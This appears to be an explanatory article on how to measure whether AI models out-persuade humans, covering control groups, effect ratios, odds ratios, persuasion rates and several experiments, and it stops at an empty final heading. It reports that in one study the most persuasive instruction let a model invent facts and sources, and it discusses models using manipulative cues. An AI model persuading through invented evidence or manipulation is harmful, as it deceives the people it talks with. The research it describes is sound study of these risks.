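# Measuring whether an AI model is twice as persuasive as a human

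## How a persuasion experiment works

An AI model is twice as persuasive as a human if people who talk with it change their views twice as much as people who talk with human persuaders about the same questions. Researchers make this comparison after subtracting the change that would have happened without any persuasion. Most experiments of this kind use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation.

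Interest in comparing AI's persuasiveness with people's comes partly from a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes" (University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post). "Superhuman" implies a comparison with people, but Altman did not say which people or what they would be trying to achieve. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a different worry, that a single model the whole world talks to might subtly convince everyone of something without anybody intending it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.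 An experiment can test whether a model beats a person in one conversation, but it is much less useful for measuring a slow shift of opinion across millions of users.

The other source is a fear about power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence could go to whoever can most readily obtain and run the most capable systems, which may well mean companies, campaigns and states that are already rich. If everyone can obtain them, influence could go instead to the firms that build the models and decide which positions those models will argue for. The paper also allows that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners against better-funded rivals. How much any of this matters depends partly on how much more persuasive a model is than the people a campaign could otherwise hire, so the size of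 the gap is of interest as well as its existence.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process and deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion more broadly, to mean influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They class deception, which means instilling false beliefs, as a type of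 manipulation. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, instead treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities of a model.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

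Most experiments measure how much people's views change, not how the change was brought about. A rise in agreement from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale counts the same whether an accurate statistic or an invented one caused it. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted how often a Google model used manipulative cues and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because cues that weren't manipulative could also cause the change. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so the size of a change of view is poor evidence of whether a model manipulated people or argued honestly.

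### From the first rating to the second

The first of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follows the basic design. A participant, called the persuadee, receives one of ten statements about British policy and rates agreement with it on three scales from 0 to 100. The average of the three is the starting attitude. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee to a human persuader, a model instructed to argue for the statement, or a model that chats about a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody tells the persuadee whether the partner is a human or a machine. The two alternate messages for two to ten turns, and the median conversation with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Then the persuadee rates the same statement again.

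People in the unrelated chat form the control group. Nobody tries to persuade them, but their ratings can still change because they reconsider a question after being asked it, hear some news, or place the slider a little differently the second time. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many studies include a group that receives no message to measure this drift.

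Measurement error alone can look like persuasion. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives the arithmetic. Let R, the repeatability of a measurement, be the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than random error. If nobody's opinion changes between two measurements, the expected change in a person's answer is still R − 1 times the first answer minus the average. With R at 0.8, someone who first answers 30 points below the average will tend to answer 6 points higher the next time. These movements cancel out across a group with the full range of opinion, but a group that researchers picked for its opposition to a statement will seem to soften whatever anyone says to it. A control group picked in the same way will seem to soften by the same amount, so researchers can subtract that change.

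The choice of control group affects the results. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group also spent time typing to a model, so the comparison excludes any effect of the activity itself on ratings. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one side, so the measured effect is how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. This effect is probably smaller than it would be if the same conversation were compared with a neutral chat, because the baselines are different.

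Random assignment guards against self-selection. If participants could choose their partner, people who are curious about AI or already half convinced might pick the model, making it look more persuasive than it is. Random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly across the groups. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent, randomly assigned 1,500 people to three groups of about 500. Their average attitudes before the treatment were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average ages were between 45.7 and 47.1. With groups of that size and opinions that varied, chance alone can easily produce a gap of a point or two. Such a gap is still worth correcting for when the effects being measured are only a few points, and researchers can do this using each participant's first rating.

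Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but if more people then drop out with one kind of partner than with another, those who remain may no longer be comparable. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 5.0% of the persuadees who had found a partner gave no usable final rating. This share was higher with human persuaders than with the models or in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how far these uneven losses could have distorted the comparison, and the direction of the result did not change.

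### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,200 people rate a statement and are randomly assigned to three groups of 400, and each group has the same average rating at the start.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat (control) | 50 | 51 | 1 | n/a |
| Human persuader | 50 | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| Model | 50 | 59 | 9 | 8 |

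The persuasive effect is the average outcome after a persuasion attempt minus the average outcome in the control group. It is 55 − 51 = 4 percentage points (pp) for the humans and 59 − 51 = 8 pp for the model, where one pp is one point on the 0–100 scale. The model is therefore exactly twice as persuasive. Without subtracting the control group's drift, the changes would be 5 and 9 points, and the model would appear 1.8 times as persuasive.

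A different 1,200 people would have produced slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval is wider when people's ratings vary more and narrower when more people take part. If the final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 400 is 25 × √(2/400), or about 1.8 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to each side. The human effect of 4 pp therefore has an interval from 0.5 to 7.5 pp, and the model's effect of 8 pp has an interval from 4.5 to 11.5 pp.

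Accounting for the first rating narrows these ranges. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, comparing people who gave the same first rating leaves an unexplained spread of 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15 points. The margin falls from 3.5 points to 2.1, which would otherwise require nearly three times as many participants. The human effect now lies between 1.9 and 6.1 pp and the model's between 5.9 and 10.1. The gap between them, also 4 pp, has the same margin of 2.1, so these data would reject the hypothesis that the two are equally persuasive. The multiple would remain much less certain, since anything from about 1.4 to about 3.7 times would fit the data. An experiment can therefore establish that a model is more persuasive with far less data than it needs to establish that the model is twice as persuasive.

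Asking the same question twice may bias the answers. The first question may prime people to think about the topic, or they may stick to their first answer to be consistent, or guess what the researchers hope to see and oblige them. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, tested designs with repeated questions and found much greater precision with little or no bias. According to a later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, the 2021 paper had 198 citations by January 2025, 88 of which served only to justify such a design. Bias matters less when comparing a model with a human, because both groups answer twice. If people's wish to be consistent shrank both effects by the same proportion, the multiple would stay the same. Answers meant to please the researchers are a bigger problem, because if they added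 2 pp to each effect in the invented example, 4 and 8 would become 6 and 10, and a true multiple of 2 would appear as 1.7.

### Outcome, human comparator and conditions

The result of a persuasion experiment depends on three choices, the first of which is what outcome to measure. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, describes experiments in which a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 25 American respondents switched. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, added that voting intentions are not actual votes. A model that doubles a human's result on a rating scale may therefore not double it on stated votes or ballots cast. Rating scales also barely capture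 some abilities that people call persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, lists building relationships, capturing attention and reshaping what a whole community takes for granted.

The human comparator is the group of people whose persuasiveness researchers compare with the model's. Linch distinguishes the median person, the median professional doing their own job, and the best humans at a given kind of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. He reserves "genuinely superhuman" for a level meaningfully above all of these. A model could be twice as persuasive as the median person and still be less persuasive than the best humans. Pay and preparation also matter, since a bored volunteer with no stake in the result is a weak opponent, however talented. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared their models with several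 groups, from randomly chosen online workers to champion debaters competing for cash prizes.

The conditions are everything else that both sides work under: the medium, the length of the conversation, the topic, the instructions to the model and the kind of people who take part. The same rules can affect the two sides differently. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting throughout to prevent human persuaders from passing off AI-generated text as their own. They acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down, because outside the laboratory a campaigner can paste in a prepared answer.

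## What "twice as persuasive" can mean

"Twice" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, where zero means none of the quantity. Length has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in either metres or feet. Temperature in degrees Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, a ratio of 1.36. Changes in temperature do have a true zero, because a rise of zero means no change on either scale. A rise of 20°C is therefore twice a rise of 10°C in Fahrenheit too (36 degrees against 18).

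A persuasive effect has a true zero, because a persuader with no effect leaves people no different from the control group. An effect of 8 points is therefore twice an effect of 4, however the scale is labelled. The zero on a 0–100 agreement scale is only the label researchers gave the strongest disagreement. If they had labelled the scale from −50 to +50, ratings of 40 and 60 would have been −10 and +10, and dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

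Percentile ranks do not show how many times more persuasive one persuader is than another either. A persuader at the 98th percentile is better than 98% of the others, but may be only slightly better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of individual persuaders within a human group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points. If those effects follow a bell curve, the effect of someone at the 98th percentile is about 1.4 percentage points larger than that of someone in the middle.

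Even with a true zero, the multiple depends on whether a point counts the same everywhere on the scale. Moving someone from 45 to 55 turns mild opposition into mild support, while moving them from 85 to 95 strengthens existing support. A simple difference in ratings treats these shifts as equal, but some other measures do not.

### One experiment, several multiples

Suppose that 20% of a control group support a policy, compared with 40% of people who have talked with a human persuader and 60% of people who have talked with a model. Write these shares as yC = 0.20, yH = 0.40 and yM = 0.60. The effect ratio is the model's effect divided by the human's:

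effect ratio = (yM − yC) / (yH − yC) = 0.40 / 0.20 = 2

A share of people has a true zero too, so it is correct to say that support is 1.5 times as high after the model as after the human. But both shares include the 20% who would have supported the policy anyway, which makes the ratio closer to 1. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The share for AI is thus 1.4 to 2 times as high as the shares for humans. If 10% of opponents would have changed sides after an unrelated chat, the AI's effect would be 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as the humans' effects.

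The difference in effects is (yM − yC) − (yH − yC). The control group cancels out, leaving yM − yH, or 20 pp. An experiment without a control group can therefore show how many points better a model is than a person, but not how many times better.

The same three shares give different multiples on other common measures:

| Measure | Formula for each persuader | Human | Model | Model compared with human |
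|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of support | y | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Persuasive effect | y − yC | 20 pp | 40 pp | 2 to 1 |
| Standardised difference (Cohen's d) | (y − yC) / s | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2 to 1 |
| Odds of support | y / (1 − y) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Effect on the log-odds | ln(odds) − ln(control odds) | 0.98 | 1.79 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Persuasion rate, if everyone assigned to a persuader talks with one | (y − yC) / (1 − yC) | 25% | 50% | 2 to 1 |

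Cohen's d is an effect divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, usually pooled over the two groups. Researchers use it to compare studies with different scales, such as a seven-point scale and a 100-point one. Within a single experiment, using d rarely changes the multiple much, because the spread of answers is similar after both persuaders. Between experiments, it can mislead because the spread may differ. Suppose one study tests a human on a varied public whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and another tests a model on like-minded students whose answers have a standard deviation of 15. If both move people by 5 points, the human's d is 0.20 and the model's is 0.33, so the model appears 1.7 times as persuasive.

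The odds of support are the share who support the policy divided by the share who do not. They are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 after talking with the human and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 after talking with the model, so the odds ratio of model to human is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. People were 1.5 times as likely to support the policy after talking with the model as after talking with the human, but readers can easily mistake the odds ratio to mean they were 2.25 times as likely. The two ratios are close only for rare outcomes. If support were 2% with the human and 3% with the model, the ratio of the shares would still be 1.5, and the odds ratio would be 1.52.

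An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so doubling an odds ratio does not mean doubling the effect. Logarithms of odds ratios can be compared this way because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The control group's odds are 0.25, and the human multiplies them by 2.67 and the model by 6. The logarithms of these odds ratios are 0.98 and 1.79, so the model's effect is about 1.8 times the human's. This is lower than the effect ratio of 2 because going from 40% to 60% is a smaller step in log-odds than going from 20% to 40%. Both answers are valid. The effect ratio is based on the number of people persuaded, which is probably what a campaign cares about, while log-odds are convenient for statistical models of yes-or-no answers.

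### Win rates and Elo scores

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which one persuader does better than the other. In the 20/40/60 example, suppose each pair has one random person from the model's group and one from the human's. Only the person from the model's group supports the policy in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and only the person from the human's group does in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The other 48% are ties. Splitting the ties equally gives the model a win rate of 60%, and discarding them gives it 36/52, or 69%. Without the ties, the model wins 2.25 times as often as it loses, which equals the odds ratio.

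Win rates measure how often one persuader does better than another, not how much better. In the earlier example with three groups of 400 people, the model had twice the human's effect, but their average final ratings were only 4 points apart. If individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, the model's persuadee has the higher final rating in only about 55% of random pairs. A tiny advantage can also produce a high win rate when researchers compare averages rather than individuals. A model that does 0.1 points better than a human on every one of 100 topics has a win rate of 100%, despite having almost no practical advantage.

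Elo scores, originally used in chess, convert win rates into ratings. A player who wins 2.25 times as often as they lose is rated 400 × log₁₀(2.25), or about 141 points, above the opponent. Only this gap is meaningful, because adding the same number to everyone's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose a model has this lead over a human. If the human's rating is set at 1,000, the model's is 1,141, which is 1.14 times as high. If the human's is set at 100, the model's is 241, which is 2.41 times as high, even though both are exactly as persuasive as before.

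### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising and elections have a further problem, which is that many people never see the message and many others already do what it recommends. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, adjusted for both when they compared studies of voters, consumers and donors. They used the persuasion rate:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, which researchers try to persuade, and C is the control group. In each group, y is the share that does what the persuader wants, and e is the share that receives the message. The share that would do it without any message is y0, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion. Multiplying f by 100 gives a percentage.

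The formula follows from a simple model. If the message reaches people at random and persuades a constant share f of those not already persuaded, then each group's result is y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's gives yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0), and dividing by (eT − eC) × (1 − y0) gives f. Researchers often cannot observe y0, in which case DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC instead. This is a good approximation if few people in the control group receive the message or the message has little effect.

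In one illustration, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point, but its persuasion rate is 50%. Only 10% of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, so the rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2).

Adjusting in this way can reverse a ranking. In a 1926 study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, but the canvassers contacted only 27% of the households assigned to them. The card's raw effect was nearly four times as large (9 percentage points against 2.4), but its persuasion rate was slightly lower (about 13% against 16%). The comparison is only illustrative, because registering and voting are different acts.

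If everyone in the 20/40/60 example talks with their assigned partner, the persuasion rates are 0.20/0.80 = 25% for the human and 0.40/0.80 = 50% for the model. The multiple is again 2, because both effects have the same denominator. Now suppose only half the people assigned to a human persuader found one available, but the group's support still rose to 40%. The human's persuasion rate would be 0.20/(0.5 × 0.80) = 50%, equal to the model's. The model would still have twice the effect on the people assigned to it, but it would be no more persuasive in an actual conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed only conversations that took place, so a shortage of available human persuaders could not lower the humans' measured effect.

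### People who move the other way

The persuasion rate has a causal meaning only under some assumptions. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person who received the message acts on it, given that they would not have acted without it. Researchers have to infer this probability from averages because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message.

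When a message argues for a policy, people can be already persuaded (they support it either way), never persuadable (they oppose it either way) or persuadable (they support it only if they get the message). Jun and Lee use "no backlash" for the assumption that nobody supports the policy only if they don't get the message. Under this assumption, for the model in the running example, 20% of people are already persuaded, 40% are persuadable and 40% are never persuadable, so the model's persuasion rate is 40/80.

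Suppose instead that the model turns some supporters, 5% of the group, against the policy. To reach the same 60% support, it must have won over 45% of the group. The true persuasion rate is then 45/80, or about 56%, though the formula still gives 50%. Jun and Lee show that when there is backlash, the rescaled effect is a lower bound on the true rate. If the human persuader turned no supporters against the policy, the model's true multiple would be 2.25. This higher multiple doesn't help a campaign, because the model also lost supporters and its net gain is the same.

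This lower bound assumes that researchers have correctly measured the effect on people who received the message. That is harder when people choose whether to watch a channel or open a letter. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, found that the commonly used measure generally differs from the causal persuasion rate and often overstates it. Experiments largely avoid this problem when everyone assigned to a persuader talks with one.

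Jun and Lee also define a reverse persuasion rate, which is the share of people agreeing after the message who would not have agreed without it. With no backlash, it is 20/40 = 50% for the human and 40/60 = 67% for the model, a ratio of only 1.3. The rate suits questions of responsibility, such as what share of a candidate's voters a television channel won over. It is a poor measure of relative skill because it cannot exceed 100%, so a persuader with a rate of 50% can at most double it.

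### When there is no room to double

Suppose the human persuader raises support from 20% to 70%, an effect of 50 pp. Twice that effect would require raising support to 120%, but the most any persuader could reach is 100%, an effect of 80 pp, or 1.6 times the human's. If everyone assigned to a persuader talks with one, the largest possible effect ratio is 1 divided by the human's persuasion rate, which is the share of people the human wins over among those who would not otherwise be supportive. Here that rate is 50/80, or 62.5%, and 1/0.625 is 1.6. A model can therefore have twice the effect only if the human wins over no more than half of those people.

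Log-odds have no such limit. Doubling the human's effect on the log-odds would raise support to about 96%. Another option is to count failures. The human leaves 30% of people unconvinced, so a model that left 15% unconvinced would halve the failures, though its effect in percentage points would be only 1.3 times the human's. Each of these is a legitimate way to describe an improvement near the top of the scale, but choosing between them after seeing which one gives a figure of two can mislead readers.

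Rating scales also limit how far each person can move, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, and 3.7 pp among people at the 75th. They suggest this may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead can shrink while the multiple stays the same. If effects of 16 points for the model and 8 for the human both halve, the lead falls from 8 points to 4, but the model is still twice as persuasive.

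The opposite problem arises when the human has almost no effect. If a person moves opinion by 0.5 points and a model by 2, the model is four times as persuasive, but the 1.5-point difference may not matter. If the human's effect is slightly negative, the ratio is also negative and has no sensible interpretation. The ratio also becomes very uncertain as the human's effect approaches zero. A multiple is much more informative when reported with the two effects.

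### Topics and audiences

A real persuader does better on some topics than on others. Suppose a human moves opinion on pensions by 4 points and a model moves it by 12, while on immigration the human moves it by 8 and the model by 6. The model is then three times as persuasive as the human on pensions but three-quarters as persuasive on immigration.

| Share of conversations about pensions | Average human effect | Average model effect | Effect ratio |
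|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 7 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Neither persuader changes between the rows, so whoever chooses the topics can choose, within limits, whether the model is twice as persuasive. The method of averaging also matters. For an equal mix, dividing the average effects gives 1.5, while averaging the two topics' multiples gives (3 + 0.75)/2, or about 1.9. Dividing the average effects is usually better, because a topic on which the human has almost no effect can produce an enormous multiple that dominates an average of multiples.

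In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, but its lead varied from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The competitive debaters had voted for the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, which probably favoured the humans, if anyone. The lead was larger among people who knew less about an issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). A population with different interests or more expertise would give a different average, even if it talked with the same models and the same human persuaders.

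Which audience is easier to persuade can depend on the measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months instead of 12. The number of purchases rose by 5% among frequent customers and by 14% among infrequent ones, which suggests that infrequent customers were more responsive. But the persuasion rate, based on the share of people who bought anything, was higher among frequent customers (7.0% against 4.3%). Many frequent customers would have bought something anyway, so those persuaded by the extra catalogues made up a larger share of the smaller group who would not have.

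### Does persuasive skill have a low ceiling?

Apart from the limits of the scale, there may be a limit to what any persuader can do with words. Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because good play by both sides always ends in a draw. In chess, by contrast, the best players beat strong amateurs almost every time, and computers beat the best players. Sceptics of superhuman persuasion think persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, or at least that luck and circumstances matter so much that extra skill soon stops helping.

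The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a version of this argument on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's podcast. He said people already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. He doubted that any "magic piece of text" could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe, and he expected that for the vast majority of tasks, AI would not become much better than human professionals.

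*Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, adds that famous persuaders may owe their success to their situation. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian royal family, but they were unusually vulnerable because they believed he could heal their son. Steve Jobs was known for bending people's sense of reality, but this had little effect outside selling computers and phones. Much ordinary persuasion also involves offering something in return, such as money, status or company, which is harder for a text-only system, however skilled.

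The main reply is that a system can exceed all humans on average without exceeding the best human in every respect. Different people respond to different persuaders, so a system that combined many persuaders' strengths and used the right approach for each listener would do better than any one of them. Suppose ten persuaders each win over 20% of an audience. Combining them adds nothing if they all win over the same people, but if their successes are independent, 89% of the audience (1 − 0.8¹⁰) would be persuaded by at least one of them.

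The argument therefore depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap and on whether a model can tell which approach will suit whom. *Levels of superpersuasion* is doubtful about matching approaches to people, because advertisers and political movements already divide people into groups, and going beyond about 100 profiles may not add much. The small spread among human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't settle how much audiences overlap, because two people with the same average effect may persuade entirely different listeners.

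The models did considerably better than the humans in the same experiments, so the humans cannot have been at the limit of what text can achieve, even though the small spread among them might seem to favour the sceptics. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. One explanation for both the small spread and the tie is that the humans were limited by how much they could type, and differences in talent mattered less.

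Experiments with thousands of rated conversations weaken another argument some sceptics make, that developers cannot easily train a model to be more persuasive because there is no cheap way to measure whether a reply changed someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because the transcripts and ratings together could be used to train persuasive models.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts predictions about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. Narayanan made two claims on the podcast that should be judged separately. A model that doubles a professional's effect on opinions about policy is evidence against the claim that AI will not do much better than professionals. It provides little evidence about whether AI can make people believe what they never wanted to believe,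 because most people are somewhat flexible about tax or transport policy. A model could be twice as persuasive as a human on such topics even if neither had any effect on someone's religion or love for their children.

A model that has the same effect as a human in a conversation could still be twice as persuasive in other senses. It might achieve that effect in half the time or with half as many exchanges, or reach twice as many people for the same money. Even if a single conversation can have only a small effect, that would not limit how many conversations a model can hold.

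## Experiments against ordinary people

The earliest comparisons between models and people used written messages, which researchers can collect cheaply and show to thousands of readers. In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to hold firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. For every claim, three online participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. Several Claude models wrote arguments of similar length for the same 56 claims.

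Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, then rated their support again. The human arguments raised support the most, but their lead over those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Each new generation of models was more persuasive than the one before, among both the small and the large models.

The method may have understated how persuasive the best model could be, because each model wrote under four different instructions and Anthropic averaged the results. The most persuasive instruction overall let the model invent facts and sources, and an unscrupulous campaign would use only that one.

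Anthropic's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. This suggests that careless answering had little effect on the results. It is much weaker evidence about how far opinions on space exploration drift when people consider them twice, because few people are undecided about the freezing point of water. The experiment can therefore rank the arguments, but without a baseline for that drift, it can't reliably measure how many times as persuasive one argument is as another.

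### Larger models and single messages

If persuasiveness grew quickly with a model's size, developers might make models more persuasive than human writers simply by building larger ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship on 25,982 American adults in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) up to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose exact sizes are unknown. Each participant read either one message of 150 to 250 words about one of ten policy issues or no message, and then gave an opinion.

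A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 pp. The effect rose by 1.26 pp for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or 0.9 pp for each doubling in size and 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the average model's effect would take about 97 times as many parameters. This is probably an underestimate, because a curve that flattens at the top fitted the results better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would move opinion by less than 1 pp more than one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two largest models.

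Much of the benefit of size may have come from basic competence. The researchers gave each message one point for legible English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, while the largest models already had full marks. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers no longer found a significant link between size and persuasiveness. They warn that this doesn't prove competence was the cause, since they could not assign it at random. They also didn't train the models to persuade, so their results concern only size.

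None of the 24 models did significantly better than the human benchmark, which consisted of only ten messages, one per issue. Researchers rather than ordinary people had written these messages, and an earlier experiment had found them persuasive. The effects of different AI messages had a standard deviation of about 3.4 pp. If human messages vary as much, the choice of messages alone gives the average of ten a standard error of 3.4/√10, or 1.1 pp, which recruiting more readers would not reduce. This error is large enough to hide a modest lead for the best models, but probably not a doubling.

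Comparing one message from each side is a fair test of who writes the better leaflet, email or social media post, but not of whether a persuader can answer an objection or find out what is bothering someone. Holding both sides to about 200 words also removes any advantage from writing faster.

### A ten-minute debate with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 live debates among 900 Americans, half between two participants and half between a participant and OpenAI's GPT-4. Software randomly assigned the topic and sides. Each side gave an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the debates of each kind, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

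When GPT-4 had this personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7% higher). When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher than in those human debates, but the interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, which is compatible with no difference. Giving the information to human opponents did not significantly change their results.

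Salvi and colleagues also express the main result as a win rate: personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is the same finding in another form. Odds 81.2% higher mean an odds ratio of 1.812. If GPT-4 wins 1.812 comparisons for every one the human wins, its share of the wins is

1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 0.644

Applying the same conversion to the confidence interval gives win rates from 56% to 72%. The conversion is exact when people can give only two answers, and approximate on a five-point scale.

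Neither figure means that GPT-4 was 81% more persuasive. What an odds ratio of 1.812 does to the number of people who agree depends on how many would have agreed after talking with a human:

| Share agreeing after a human opponent | Share agreeing after personalised GPT-4 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 56% |
| 50% | 64% | 29% |
| 80% | 88% | 10% |

Even these increases compare levels of agreement rather than persuasive effects. The win rate also leaves out ties, which are probably common with only five possible answers. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would do better in 39% of all comparisons and the human in 21%.

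A simpler analysis in the same paper shows the size of the difference more clearly. Participants moved 0.36 points further towards personalised GPT-4 than towards a human opponent, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Because a scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, this equals 9 pp on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a substantial lead for a ten-minute debate, but the estimate comes from only about 150 people who faced the personalised model and 300 who faced an ordinary human opponent.

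This lead can't sensibly be turned into a multiple, because the experiment had no group without an opponent and people who debated a human tended to move away from that opponent's position. One likely reason is that writing arguments for their assigned side during the debate partly convinced them. The researchers could have separated this self-persuasion from the opponent's influence by including a group that wrote such arguments but received no replies.

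The human opponents were online workers who received a flat fee of €2.50 and often had to defend a position they didn't hold. To check whether defending such a position made them less persuasive, Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only opponents who already agreed with their assigned side. Personalised GPT-4 was still more persuasive, with odds 122.8% higher, but so few debates remained that the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. The humans also had little time to write, but their texts were longer than those of GPT-4, which was told to use only one or two sentences at each stage. GPT-4 therefore did not win by producing more text.

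The original paper concluded that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that part of the evidence for this came from a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher for GPT-4 with the information than without it, but the interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If the information made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, rather than 4% as the original paper had reported. The usual threshold for significance is 5%, so the difference is not significant. Personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans and ordinary GPT-4 did not, but this doesn't establish that the two versions of GPT-4 differ.

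Other experiments also give little reason to think that personal information explains GPT-4's lead. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored to individual readers and untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

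### A quiz with right and wrong answers

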